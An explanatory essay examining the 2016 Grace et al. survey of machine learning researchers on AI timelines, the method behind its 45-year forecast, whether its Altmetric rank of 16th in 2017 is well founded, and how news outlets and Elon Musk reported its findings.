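# Was the Grace et al. AI expert survey among 2017's most-discussed papers?

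## The 2016 survey and the paper that reported it

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports what machine learning researchers expect of their field. Katja Grace, its lead author, writes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that it was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives the same rank on its page for the paper and credits the count to Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research.

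The paper reports a survey that Grace and John Salvatier ran in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace and Salvatier were at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, and the others were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Yale, or both. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the work.

### Who answered, and when the results came out

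The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. Its population was everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 of these researchers, and 352 (21%) responded. The team offered payment and left the survey's content and aims out of the invitation so that strong views about AI would have less effect on who replied. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes. Each person received only a random selection of the questions, so most results come from fewer than 352 people, and some narrower forecasts come from as few as 24.

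The paper appeared in May 2017, almost a year after the survey closed, on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that authors make public before peer review). In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) apologised for the delay, explaining that the team had been trying not to spoil the newsworthiness of the results for academic publishers. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research accepted the paper on 30 April 2018 and published it on 31 July in a special track on AI and Society. It appeared there as *Viewpoint* (2018), with that label added before the original title. Anyone who discussed the paper in 2017 was therefore discussing a preprint.

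### Every task, or every job

The central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI), respondents were also told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist while many people were still employed.

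Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do all tasks better and at lower cost than humans. This definition was stricter than the one in the survey they used as a model, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues noted that a looser definition ought to produce earlier dates.

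A smaller group of respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labor, defined in the survey as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when people could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The two questions produced very different answers. The aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. For full automation of labor, it was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120.

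The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. A job is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 77 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the questions were assigned at random, and two random groups should roughly agree. The same inconsistency appears in forecasts for a single occupation. Among respondents who gave dates for set probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines replacing AI researchers was 50 years, compared with 40 years for a 50% chance of machines doing every task.

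The questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar gap in later surveys and wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know its cause. Having to think of a specific job that would be hard to automate seems a likelier cause than the clause about disruption, but the two differences always occurred together in the questionnaire, so its data cannot separate their effects.

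### How the 45 years came about

The 45-year figure is the product of a calculation in three steps.

Each respondent first supplied three points. Some answered in a fixed-probability form: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI? Others answered in a fixed-year form: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For jobs the last interval was 50 years. The 40 was a typo, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the paper's own appendix lists 10, 25 and 50.)

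Grace and colleagues then turned each person's three points into a continuous curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as the years pass. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of such curves with two adjustable parameters. If a respondent's answers pair the years t₁, t₂ and t₃ with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the fitted curve G is the member of the family that makes

(G(t₁) − p₁)² + (G(t₂) − p₂)² + (G(t₃) − p₃)²

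as small as possible.

Last, they averaged the curves. For each future year t they took the mean of everyone's probabilities,

A(t) = (G₁(t) + G₂(t) + … + Gₙ(t)) / n,

and read off the year in which A reaches one half.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined this method using data from the 2023 edition of the survey. A two-parameter curve generally cannot pass through three points, and some fits were poor. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Still, replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the aggregate. The choice between a mean and a median affected it much more.

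If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2061 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which neither of them believes. A minority who expect HLMI very early can also raise the mean probability substantially. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate reached 10% after 9 years, but the median respondent in the fixed-probability group put the 10% point at 15 years. The median respondent in the fixed-year group gave only a 1% chance within ten years and 10% within twenty. The gap was much larger for full automation of labor, where the aggregate stood at 10% after 20 years and the median fixed-year answer was 0.01%.

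The form of the question also affected the forecasts. The median respondent said HLMI would have an even chance of existing in 40 years, but put the chance at only 30% when asked how likely it was in 40 years, which is logically the same question. Fixed-year questions also produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and jobs. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they averaged over both. This is reasonable, but it means that the headline date depends partly on a choice about wording.

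### Wide disagreement under one number

Respondents disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive, so "Experts say 45 years" wrongly suggests a consensus. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Grace and colleagues used the place of undergraduate study as a stand-in for origin, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. The 45-year figure falls between the regional forecasts and describes neither group. Citation counts and seniority did not predict a person's forecast.

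The respondents seem to have been unaware of how much they disagreed. Grace reported that when asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, more than half of those who answered said "not much."

### Dates for particular tasks, and the 5%

The abstract also lists forecasts for more familiar kinds of work. Each date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, though the abstract doesn't give that probability with them.

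| Forecast | Year | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Translating about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Task |
| Writing a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Task |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Occupation |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Occupation |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Task |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Occupation |

Each respondent saw four of 32 tasks and estimated when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do each one in under a year if it chose to. The 2024 forecast for translation could therefore be correct even if no lab had chosen to build such a system by then. In the aggregate forecast, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

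Grace warned against reading the list as a single ranking. Questions about occupations had drawn much later dates than the question about HLMI, and it was unclear which of the two the task questions resembled. A job also involves more than the task that shares its name. The paper's timeline puts "math research" well before "AI researcher", but the first is a task (proving publishable theorems) and the second is a whole occupation, so the order is weak evidence of which field is harder. One appendix table probably has its row labels in the wrong order. It places truck driving 31 to 46 years away in every region it covers, whereas the 2027 date implies 11 years.

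In another question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They do not add up to 100% because each is a separate median. At least half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher. Extinction was only an example, and Grace conceded in the *FAQ* that it is not entirely clear what sort of catastrophe respondents had in mind. In 2017 she thought the 5% figure deserved special note but acknowledged that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". In a separate question, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

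### Did the respondents resemble those who stayed silent?

Almost four out of five of the researchers contacted did not answer. Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that "we don't know" what they think. But the team could compare their backgrounds with those of respondents. It collected details from public sources, such as academic websites and Google Scholar, on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents.

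Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin as small. Their own table is less comfortable.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,740.5 | 4,528.0 | 0.011 |
| Mean years in field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.283 |
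| Undergraduate study in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.307 |

People who did not respond to the survey had on average 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field than those who did. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large in samples of this size, and the difference in citations is too large to call "small". The survey reached many eminent researchers, but its respondents tended to be more junior than the population as a whole.

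Grace and colleagues have a fair argument that this did not distort the forecasts much. Among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a person gave for HLMI, so a few more senior respondents would probably not have changed the aggregate much. Origin did strongly predict the date, but respondents and non-respondents were similar in origin. The slight surplus of North Americans would, if anything, have made the forecast a little late. Grace and colleagues claim only to rule out a large bias from the traits they measured, and they accept that unmeasured traits could matter. An interest in the far future of AI is an obvious candidate. They kept the invitation vague to guard against that bias, though people who opened the survey and disliked the questions could still leave. By Grace's count, about three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about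 good and bad outcomes.

The respondent counts also differ. The paper gives 352 respondents in its main text and 406 in the comparison, while Grace's post gives 355 for the outcomes question alone. This may be because people had to complete different amounts of the questionnaire to be included in each count, but the paper does not address the difference.

A survey of different people produced similar dates, so a date around 2060 was evidently not peculiar to those who answered the 2016 survey. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) questioned 200 authors from two other AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in January and February 2017. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, the same year that Grace and colleagues' 45 years point to, and 2065 among the roboticists. The results are not exactly comparable, because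 Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's looser definition and took medians where Grace and colleagues averaged curves. The looser definition should have produced earlier dates, so Walsh's respondents were, if anything, more cautious.

Whether AI researchers can forecast AI well is a separate question, and Grace and colleagues raise doubts about it themselves. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose predictions did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also offer counterarguments: progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, and pooled predictions tend to beat those of a random individual. According to a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Grace considers such guesses only weak evidence.

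## What the rank of 16th measures

### Where the number comes from

The claim has been worded in several ways. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for Grace and colleagues' paper lists it as "#16 in Altmetric's most discussed articles of 2017". On the *Media* page of her website, Katja Grace lists "16th most discussed paper in the world" among her honours, credits Altmetric, and adds that the company recorded 137 news stories. Her *FAQ* for AI Impacts also says "in the world" but doesn't mention Altmetric beside the claim. Both of Grace's versions present a rank on one company's list as a worldwide rank, and readers of the second can't tell who compiled it.

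The word "discussed" came from Altmetric. Its press release, which appeared as STM Publishing News' *What Are the Most Popular Scientific Studies of 2017?* (2017), introduced the list as the year's "most widely discussed and shared academic papers". On the same day, Stacy Konkiel of Altmetric wrote to a mailing list of research-metrics specialists that the papers had "attracted the most attention" (Konkiel 2017, *Altmetric's Top 100 is here!*), which is closer to what the company measures.

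Two outside sources confirm that the paper was on the list. According to *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017), from NISO, an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, Altmetric ranked the papers by their Attention Scores on 15 November 2017. By that date the survey paper had been mentioned in 137 news stories, 4,708 tweets and 24 Facebook posts. *RealKM Magazine* reviewed the paper in January 2018, in a series on papers from the list. Neither source gives the paper's rank or score. The NISO press release names the top ten, and the paper is not among them, which is consistent with a rank of 16th but doesn't prove it.

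The rank of 16th therefore rests on statements by the lead author and the Centre. It is probably right. Altmetric published the ranking and put its data on Figshare, a public repository, so an error would have been easy to catch.

### How the score works

The Altmetric Attention Score is a weighted count of mentions, which are the news stories, posts and other items that Altmetric links to a piece of research. The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* lists the default weights as 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for Wikipedia or a policy document, 1 for a tweet and 0.25 for a Facebook post.

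Altmetric also adjusts how much each mention adds to a paper's score. According to its documentation from January 2017, it sorts news outlets into tiers by their reach, so a story in *The New York Times* adds more than one in a small specialist publication. Only an outlet's first story about a paper counts. A retweet counts as 0.85 of a tweet because it is secondhand attention. The value of a tweet also depends on the size of the account's following, how often it tweets about research, and whether it keeps promoting papers from the same journal. A very influential person's tweet might add 1.1 points, while a journal's tweet advertising its own article adds less than a tweet from an unconnected researcher. According to the Adelaide guide, if one person tweets about the same paper twice, Altmetric ignores the second tweet.

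Altmetric's count misses a good deal of discussion. It tracks only public attention, which rules out email, private forums and journal clubs. It counts a news story only if the story links to the paper or gives enough detail for the company's text-mining software to identify it. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), an academic publishing blog he founded, that Altmetric also had no data from LinkedIn, ResearchGate or Chinese platforms such as WeChat. One of his readers pointed out that it could track public Facebook pages but not personal profiles. This may partly explain why the survey paper had nearly two hundred tweets for every Facebook post.

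### Estimating the paper's score

NISO's counts allow a rough calculation. At the default weights the paper would have scored

137 × 8 + 4,708 × 1 + 24 × 0.25 = 1,096 + 4,708 + 6 = 5,810,

with about 81% of the points coming from tweets. The top paper, a study in *The Lancet* of diet and heart disease in 18 countries, scored 5,876, according to Enago's *Altmetric Identifies the Top 100 Articles for 2017*. That would leave the survey paper only 66 points short of first place, and the sum omits blog posts and several other kinds of mention. Fourteen blog posts would have closed the gap.

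If the paper really came 16th with 5,810 points, fourteen other papers must have squeezed into those 66 points. It is far more likely that Altmetric counted many of the paper's mentions at less than their default weight. (The calculation doesn't show that the paper would have come near the top if Altmetric had discounted nothing, because the 5,876 is itself a score after discounts.)

The rule on retweets cannot have made a very large difference by itself, because even if all 4,708 tweets had been retweets, the total would still have been about 5,104. The other adjustments to tweets can lower the score much more. In 2021 Anderson reported that Altmetric had quietly cut the weight of a tweet from 1 to 0.25. Altmetric denied this. In *A 'no update' update*, Christian explained that the company had changed only its documentation, and that a tweet could count for anything from 0.25 to just over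 1, most commonly 0.25. Christian does not say how long this had been so, but if the same range applied in 2017, the survey paper's score could have been as low as about 2,279 with the news stories at full weight.

Two examples suggest, however, that the most common value is sometimes not close to the average. In *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, Davis (2021) calculated that a *Nature* paper on the coronavirus should have scored 3,000 with tweets at 1 point each, or 1,601 with tweets at 0.25. Its actual score was 2,540. If everything else counted in full, its tweets must have averaged about 0.75 points. A *JAMA* article with one blog post and 25 tweets scored 25, which leaves 20 points for the tweets, or 0.8 each. Davis picked these papers because their scores did not add up, so they may not be typical.

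| Average value of a tweet | Points from tweets | Estimated total | Share from tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default weight) | 4,708 | 5,810 | 81% |
| 0.85 (all retweets, no other discount) | 4,002 | 5,104 | 78% |
| 0.75 (as in Davis's *Nature* example) | 3,531 | 4,633 | 76% |
| 0.25 (the most common value) | 1,177 | 2,279 | 52% |

The news total is also uncertain, because it depends on each outlet's tier and on how many of the 137 stories were an outlet's second or third. But whatever the news total, tweets probably accounted for more than half of the score.

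The survey paper relied unusually heavily on Twitter, even for a list full of papers that did well there. When Anderson applied the default weights to the whole Top 100, news supplied 54% of the points and Twitter 42%. For the survey paper, news supplied 19% and Twitter 81%. The list as a whole had about six tweets for every news story, while the survey paper had 34. Giving tweets less weight lowers every paper's score, but it lowers this one's more than that of a paper that reached a similar total through news coverage. This is probably why the survey paper ranked only 16th with 5,810 points at default weights.

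Baker (2018), in *Data bite* for *Times Higher Education*, found that tweets also tracked the final score across the list better than other kinds of mention did. This is compatible with Anderson's result, because news can supply most of the points while differences in tweeting do more to determine how the papers rank.

### The argument over the weights

Anderson saw no justification for the weights, such as giving a news story 8 points instead of 3 or 15, or counting a tweet as much as four Facebook posts. He found no sign that Altmetric had tested these values against anything or that it revised them as platforms rose and declined. Google+ was fading in 2017, yet a post there still counted as much as a tweet. He thought the list basically measured news coverage and its amplification on Twitter, which favoured prominent authors at large institutions and journals with good press offices.

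The last part of this applies only somewhat to the survey paper. Its authors had the backing of Oxford and Yale, but as a preprint it had no journal to promote it.

Euan Adie, Altmetric's founder, replied in the comments and conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that the weightings were "unquestionably subjective" and that he was not sure correct ones existed. He said a university press office and a journal might reasonably disagree about whether it matters more that people read a paper or that its main finding spreads widely. Altmetric relied on what its users said felt right. Adie said the Top 100 began as a "simple, catchy way" of showing that people talked about research online.

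This is a fair defence of using weights, but it does not answer Davis's complaint, made four years later, that nobody outside the company can reproduce a score. One of his readers cited a paper that scored 9 with one blog post and one tweet, which are worth at most 6 points under the published weights. Cat Williams, Altmetric's chief operating officer, replied that anyone can inspect the mentions behind a score and that people should look at those before the number. But inspecting the mentions does not show how much each one contributed. Davis thought Altmetric should either publish the value of every mention or drop the score.

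The survey paper's rank of 16th is less exact than it looks. The paper would probably have ranked higher if every tweet had counted at full value, since it seems to have had more tweets than papers with similar scores. It would probably have ranked lower if only news stories had counted.

### What "in the world" leaves out

The Top 100 covered only papers from 15 November 2016 to 15 November 2017 (ScienceAlert, 2017), so it excluded older papers, however much people discussed them in 2017. It included five papers from December 2016, by Anderson's count, and nothing written about the survey after mid-November affected the survey's rank. The cutoff was probably not unfair to the survey, which had been public for about six months, since the average paper on the list was 197 days old. Age also seems to have mattered less than one might expect, as a paper only seven days old came 50th.

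Altmetric also removed opinion pieces. In an announcement that Price (2017) reproduces in *Rankings*, the company acknowledged that Barack Obama's article on climate change in *Science* would otherwise have come first. With that article included, the survey paper would have been 17th at best, and lower if other opinion pieces had also outscored it.

In the same announcement, Altmetric described the requirement as "primarily research & peer reviewed". The survey paper was a preprint that no journal had yet accepted, but "primarily" leaves room for exceptions. Altmetric stated the rule more fully for the 2018 list: a paper had to be a peer-reviewed article or a preprint "intended for publication". The survey paper would have qualified, because Grace and colleagues had academic publishers in mind before they released it. Altmetric may have applied the same rule in 2017 without stating it.

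Altmetric advises people to compare scores only within a discipline, and warned in its 2017 documentation that a "popular" physics paper may score far below an "average" genetics paper. The Top 100 of 2017 nevertheless ranked all fields together, and 53 of its papers were in medical science. NISO identified only three from information science, including the survey paper. Ranking 16th is in one way more impressive for a machine learning preprint than it looks, though a forecast of when machines will take people's jobs has a much wider audience than most computer science.

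By 2020, Altmetric had switched to selecting the five highest-scoring pieces of research in each subject, and the following year it stopped producing an official Top 100, as Condon announced in *Re-imagining the top 100* (2021). A 2017 rank therefore cannot be compared with one from a few years later.

The survey paper still received a lot of attention. In the announcement that Price reproduces, Altmetric says it tracked over 18.5 million mentions of 2.2 million pieces of research in the past year, or about eight each. The survey paper had at least 4,869. The evidence comfortably supports calling it "one of the most mentioned new research papers of 2017, by Altmetric's count", but the list can't support a description as precise and broad as "16th most discussed paper in the world".

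### Whether a mention is a discussion

A mention can involve very little discussion. Most of the entries on two pages of Altmetric's stored record of tweets about the survey paper are retweets of one account's post. That post repeats the paper's title, says that AI will outperform humans in many activities within ten years, and ends with hashtags. Several other accounts used almost the same text in their own posts.

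These tweets are undated, and some or all of them may come from after the November cutoff, so we can't tell from them why the paper ranked 16th. They are examples of what Altmetric can count. At 0.85 points each, a hundred retweets from different people would add 85 points, slightly more than ten news stories at the default weight.

Some of the entries discuss the survey's results. One person was astonished by how widely the experts' predictions varied, and another made a similar point in French while explaining the basis of an analysis. On the second page of the Altmetric record, somebody replied to the technology analyst Benedict Evans that, according to the survey, at least a quarter of AI researchers expected autonomous trucks to match human drivers by 2021. Before adjustments for the account, that reply would get the same single point as a tweet with only the title and a link.

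*Tweeting and Retweeting Scientific Articles* (Price, 2024) summarises a study in *Scientometrics* which found that bots had posted 20% of original tweets about scientific papers but only 2% of retweets. Retweets were also more likely than original tweets to contain natural conversational sentences (63% against 45%) and images (41.5% against 23%). The study concluded that attention on Twitter may owe more to human interaction and pictures than to interest in the research. If that holds for the survey paper, its retweets came mostly from people, but they may have been responding to the person who posted it or to the look of the post, and could have retweeted it without opening the paper.

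The 137 news stories are better evidence of discussion, because a journalist had to write about the survey or at least an editor had to run the story. Some may still be copies, since the *MIT Technology Review* article also appeared in *Business Insider*, according to Grace's list of coverage.

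## What the news reports said

Altmetric's figure of 137 news stories counts them regardless of their content. News outlets mostly reported the survey's dates accurately but were often careless with the probabilities attached to them.

### 137 stories and a list of 23

AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists only 23 outlets, blogs and trade sites, from the BBC and Newsweek to Slator, which covers the translation industry.

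The list is incomplete. AI Impacts presents it as the coverage "that we know of" and invites additions. The list omits The Economist, which the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper by Grace and colleagues names among the outlets that covered the survey. It also omits the World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) and most of the outlets that reported Elon Musk's reply to the forecast. El País is missing too, although beneath Grace's post of 8 June 2017 there is a link from a Spanish legal-services site that had copied an El País article, with a headline that translates as "Machines won't retire us until 2140".

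Copies probably account for more of the difference. AI Impacts files a repost under the original article, as with the BBC report that OECD Forum also ran. The World Economic Forum republished *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (Weller and Gould, 2017) from Business Insider, and another site reposted ZDNet's *AI experts predict the future* (Tung, 2017). If Altmetric counted each copy as a separate story, a few dozen original articles could have produced a much larger total. This is an inference, because Grace gives the figure of 137 on her website beside a list she calls "abridged" and doesn't say how many of the stories were copies.

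The two tallies also cover different periods and types of source. Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (2017) is on AI Impacts' list but came out on 15 December, a month after the cutoff for the 137. AI Impacts describes six of its 23 entries as blogs, which Altmetric scores separately from news.

### Which forecast led

Katja Grace's website lists the headlines of 23 reports from 2017. Eight use the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), either as 45 years or as 2060, and thirteen give no date. ZDNet led with the forecasts for truck drivers (2027) and surgeons (2053). Only The Register led with the forecast for all jobs, with "Your job might be automated within 120 years".

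New Scientist and Newsweek both led with 2060. The Daily Mail used both forecasts in its headline, with "just 45 years" for all tasks and "the next century" for every job. The second phrase is correct only if it means the 22nd century, not the next hundred years. The BBC's headline was a question about how long it would take to automate the reader's job. According to AI Impacts, the BBC article described what robots could already do, including a detailed passage on folding clothes, and discussed the survey's predictions in that context. AI Impacts also says that The Register reported both of the survey's main predictions and the wide variation between respondents.

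MIT Technology Review's headline did not include a date. Its article probably also appeared, unsigned, in Robotics Law Journal as *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), which contains an argument about working lives that AI Impacts attributes to MIT Technology Review. That text starts with the dates for particular tasks, then covers the 45-year forecast and the regional gap, but omits the 122-year one.

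Three other reports show how much the details varied: one from the British radio station LBC (2017), *AI to beat humans in 2060* from Nature World News (2017), and *When Machines Overtake Us* by Hans (2017) for the trade site RTInsights.

| Report | First forecast in the text | Forecast for all jobs | Disagreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years | 50% chance within 122 years | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |
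| Weller and Gould | Truck driving by 2027 | By 2136, no probability | None |
| LBC | AI better at everything in under 50 years | 50% chance by 2140 | None |
| Nature World News | 50% chance in 45 years, "or in 2060" | Within 120 years, no probability | None |
| Hans | 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years | Nearly 125 years, according to "most experts" | Regional gap of 44 years |
| Robotics Law Journal | Translation by 2024 | None | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |

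Some of the reports contain mistakes. Weller and Gould gave 2051 for all tasks and 2136 for all jobs. The survey's estimates were 45 and 120 years from 2016, or 2061 and 2136, so 2051 looks like a ten-year error. Axios opened by saying that, according to the study, AI systems would rapidly become superior to humans once HLMI existed. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance of that happening within two years of HLMI.

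Tech Republic's headline gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans "in every job" within 45 years. The survey gave that forecast for every task, not every job. According to AI Impacts' summary, one of the article's closing points gave 122 years for automating all jobs, so a careful reader would have seen two forecasts that seemed incompatible, with no explanation.

According to AI Impacts, the disagreement between regions, which the paper's abstract mentioned, was among the details that news coverage most often emphasised. But the two regional averages show little of how much individuals differed. In a post reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017), Scott Alexander pointed out that several respondents were almost certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He also thought the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs made it hard to believe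 that AI experts had a strong opinion at all. Alexander disclosed that the lead author was his girlfriend, but he was more critical of the headline number than most news reports were.

### How a 50% chance became "by 2060"

New Scientist's headline was "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". Rounding 2061 to 2060 does no harm, but omitting the probability does, because the aggregate forecast gave HLMI only an even chance of existing by 2061. The Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma ran a blunter headline, in which AI is better than humans at everything in 2060.

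Other outlets put the date in the headline but the probability only in the text. Digital Journal gave the 50% in the first sentence of *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, and HuffPost gave it in the second paragraph of *Will AI best all humans tasks by 2060?* CTV News fit both "50/50 chance" and 45 years into a one-line headline, so lack of space doesn't do much to explain why the others left the probability out.

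People discussing the news reports soon left out the probability as well. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a blogger at Utrecht University read New Scientist as saying that AI would outperform humans on every task around 2060, and rejected the prediction. The blogger thought that existing kinds of computer would never write good poems, do philosophy or understand mathematics. Someone with that view would also reject a 50% chance, but the blogger was responding to a firmer forecast than the researchers had made.

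Grace and colleagues share some of the blame, because journalists copied the dates for particular tasks from their paper's abstract, which leaves out the probabilities. But the journalists themselves turned predictions about what machines could do into predictions about job losses. ZDNet's headline had truck drivers "out of jobs by 2027", though the survey had asked only when machines could do the work. According to AI Impacts, the South African site 2OceansVibe did better on this point by noting that some jobs might stay with humans even after machines could do them.

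### Forty years and the length of a career

A writer in the Robotics Law Journal objected that 40 years is about the length of a working life. Anything predicted to happen later than that will happen after everyone now working has retired, so, the writer argued, it can't depend on any technology that today's experts have practical experience with. A forecast of about 40 years therefore calls for caution.

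AI Impacts replied briefly, in brackets, that it had found no evidence for this theory. The survey's own results allow a rough test. If researchers were choosing dates just beyond their own retirement, senior ones should have chosen earlier dates than junior ones, because they had fewer years left. But seniority made no difference to the forecasts, according to the same article. Grace also reported a median answer of 90 years among respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance of all occupations being automated, and their careers were presumably no longer than anyone else's.

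One result does fit the theory. The median answer to the equivalent question about HLMI was exactly 40 years, by which some respondents may simply have meant "not in my time". The survey can't rule this out. The point about practical experience also holds, though it applies to any distant forecast, whether of 40 years or 90.

The writer also objected that respondents expected AI to beat humans at the board game Go in about 2027, twelve years out, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did so within two. Hans used the same example. This criticism is weaker because the survey question assumed that the machine had played only as many practice games as its human opponent, and AlphaGo had played far more, as ZDNet explained. The survey also opened two months after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so respondents can't have been trying to predict that win.

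Some sceptics' views were largely compatible with the survey. Nature World News quoted Eleni Vasilaki of the University of Sheffield, who saw little evidence that AI with human-like versatility would appear "anytime soon". Many of the researchers who gave it an even chance within 45 years could have agreed with her.

### Musk's reply

On Monday 5 June 2017, Musk replied to a tweet in which New Scientist had shared its article, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030*. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* quotes his reply. He thought the date was "probably closer to 2030 to 2040" and added that "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". In a second tweet, he said he hoped he was wrong. Teslarati's copies of the tweets are dated 6 June, probably because of the time difference.

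Musk gave a range of 2030 to 2040, and headline writers used only the earlier year. Fox News' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence will beat humans at everything by 2030* opens with the claim that computers will outmatch human brains "within just 13 years". International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* erred in the other direction, with a headline that gave humanity 30 years, or until 2047.

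Musk's reply produced a second round of stories, which often used the survey as background to his opinion. Fox News reported the 2060 date and the 120 years for all jobs without saying that these were forecasts of a 50% chance, and credited several of the task forecasts to Oxford researchers, who had only collected them. A few writers compared Musk's prediction with the survey. International Business Times mentioned that some respondents expected the advances as early as he did. Futurism found his range less radical when compared with the 30 years that researchers from Asia expected, while Hunter-Hart, in *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans*, called it "much more extreme" than the survey's forecast.

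Musk's explanation of the 2060 date was wrong. Each respondent could assume whatever pace of progress seemed right, and nobody had extended a straight line to reach the date. Respondents also had acceleration in mind, since Hans reports that 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. Musk may still have been right that they underestimated the acceleration, but his tweet only used the word "exponential" and gave no evidence.

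### The 5% figure, then and later

News reports in 2017 treated the median answer of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome as a detail, usually a reassuring one, and none of the 23 headlines on Grace's website contains the figure. AI Impacts found that reports generally described it as low. According to AI Impacts, New Scientist considered it less alarming than the likely social upheaval, and the Daily Mail and Tekniikan Maailma treated it as good news. Nature World News wrote of "only a 5 percent chance" of extinction. LBC used similar wording, but compared the outcome to the *Terminator* films and credited the number to "computer calculations", when it was the median of researchers' answers to a questionnaire. Hans called it "either reassuringly low or surprisingly high".

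The median in the 2023 edition of the survey was also 5%. Of the nine headlines from January 2024 on Katja Grace's website, six are about human extinction, and five of those give the percentage. In 2017, New Scientist had led with the year 2060; in 2024 it led with "a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct". Business Insider kept the reassuring tone of the earlier coverage ("only a 5% chance") but moved the number into its headline.

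Since the 5% figure had not changed, the difference in coverage must come from what editors considered news. By 2024 ChatGPT had been in public use for more than a year, and outlets were already asking whether such systems threatened humanity, as Kyodo News did in a 2023 headline. Another likely reason is that the abstract of the 2017 paper didn't mention the 5%, so a hurried reporter could have missed it. The later headlines were no more exact than the earlier reports, since extinction was still only an example of an extremely bad outcome.

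The articles Grace selected may make the change look more complete than it was. TIME (2024) led with how much forecasters disagreed, and VentureBeat with a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks. Allwork.Space's *AI experts predict 50% chance that AI will automate all human jobs* (2024), which is not on Grace's list, led with jobs and the year 2116. It then described 2116 as the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, confusing jobs with tasks as Tech Republic had in 2017.

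## Whether the paper influenced the debate on AI timelines

A paper influences a debate when it changes what other people ask, believe or decide. The survey's rank on Altmetric's list shows that many people shared it, and the news stories show that editors expected readers to be interested. But people can share a forecast, or read about it, without changing their opinion. Elon Musk, for example, helped publicise the survey by disagreeing with it.

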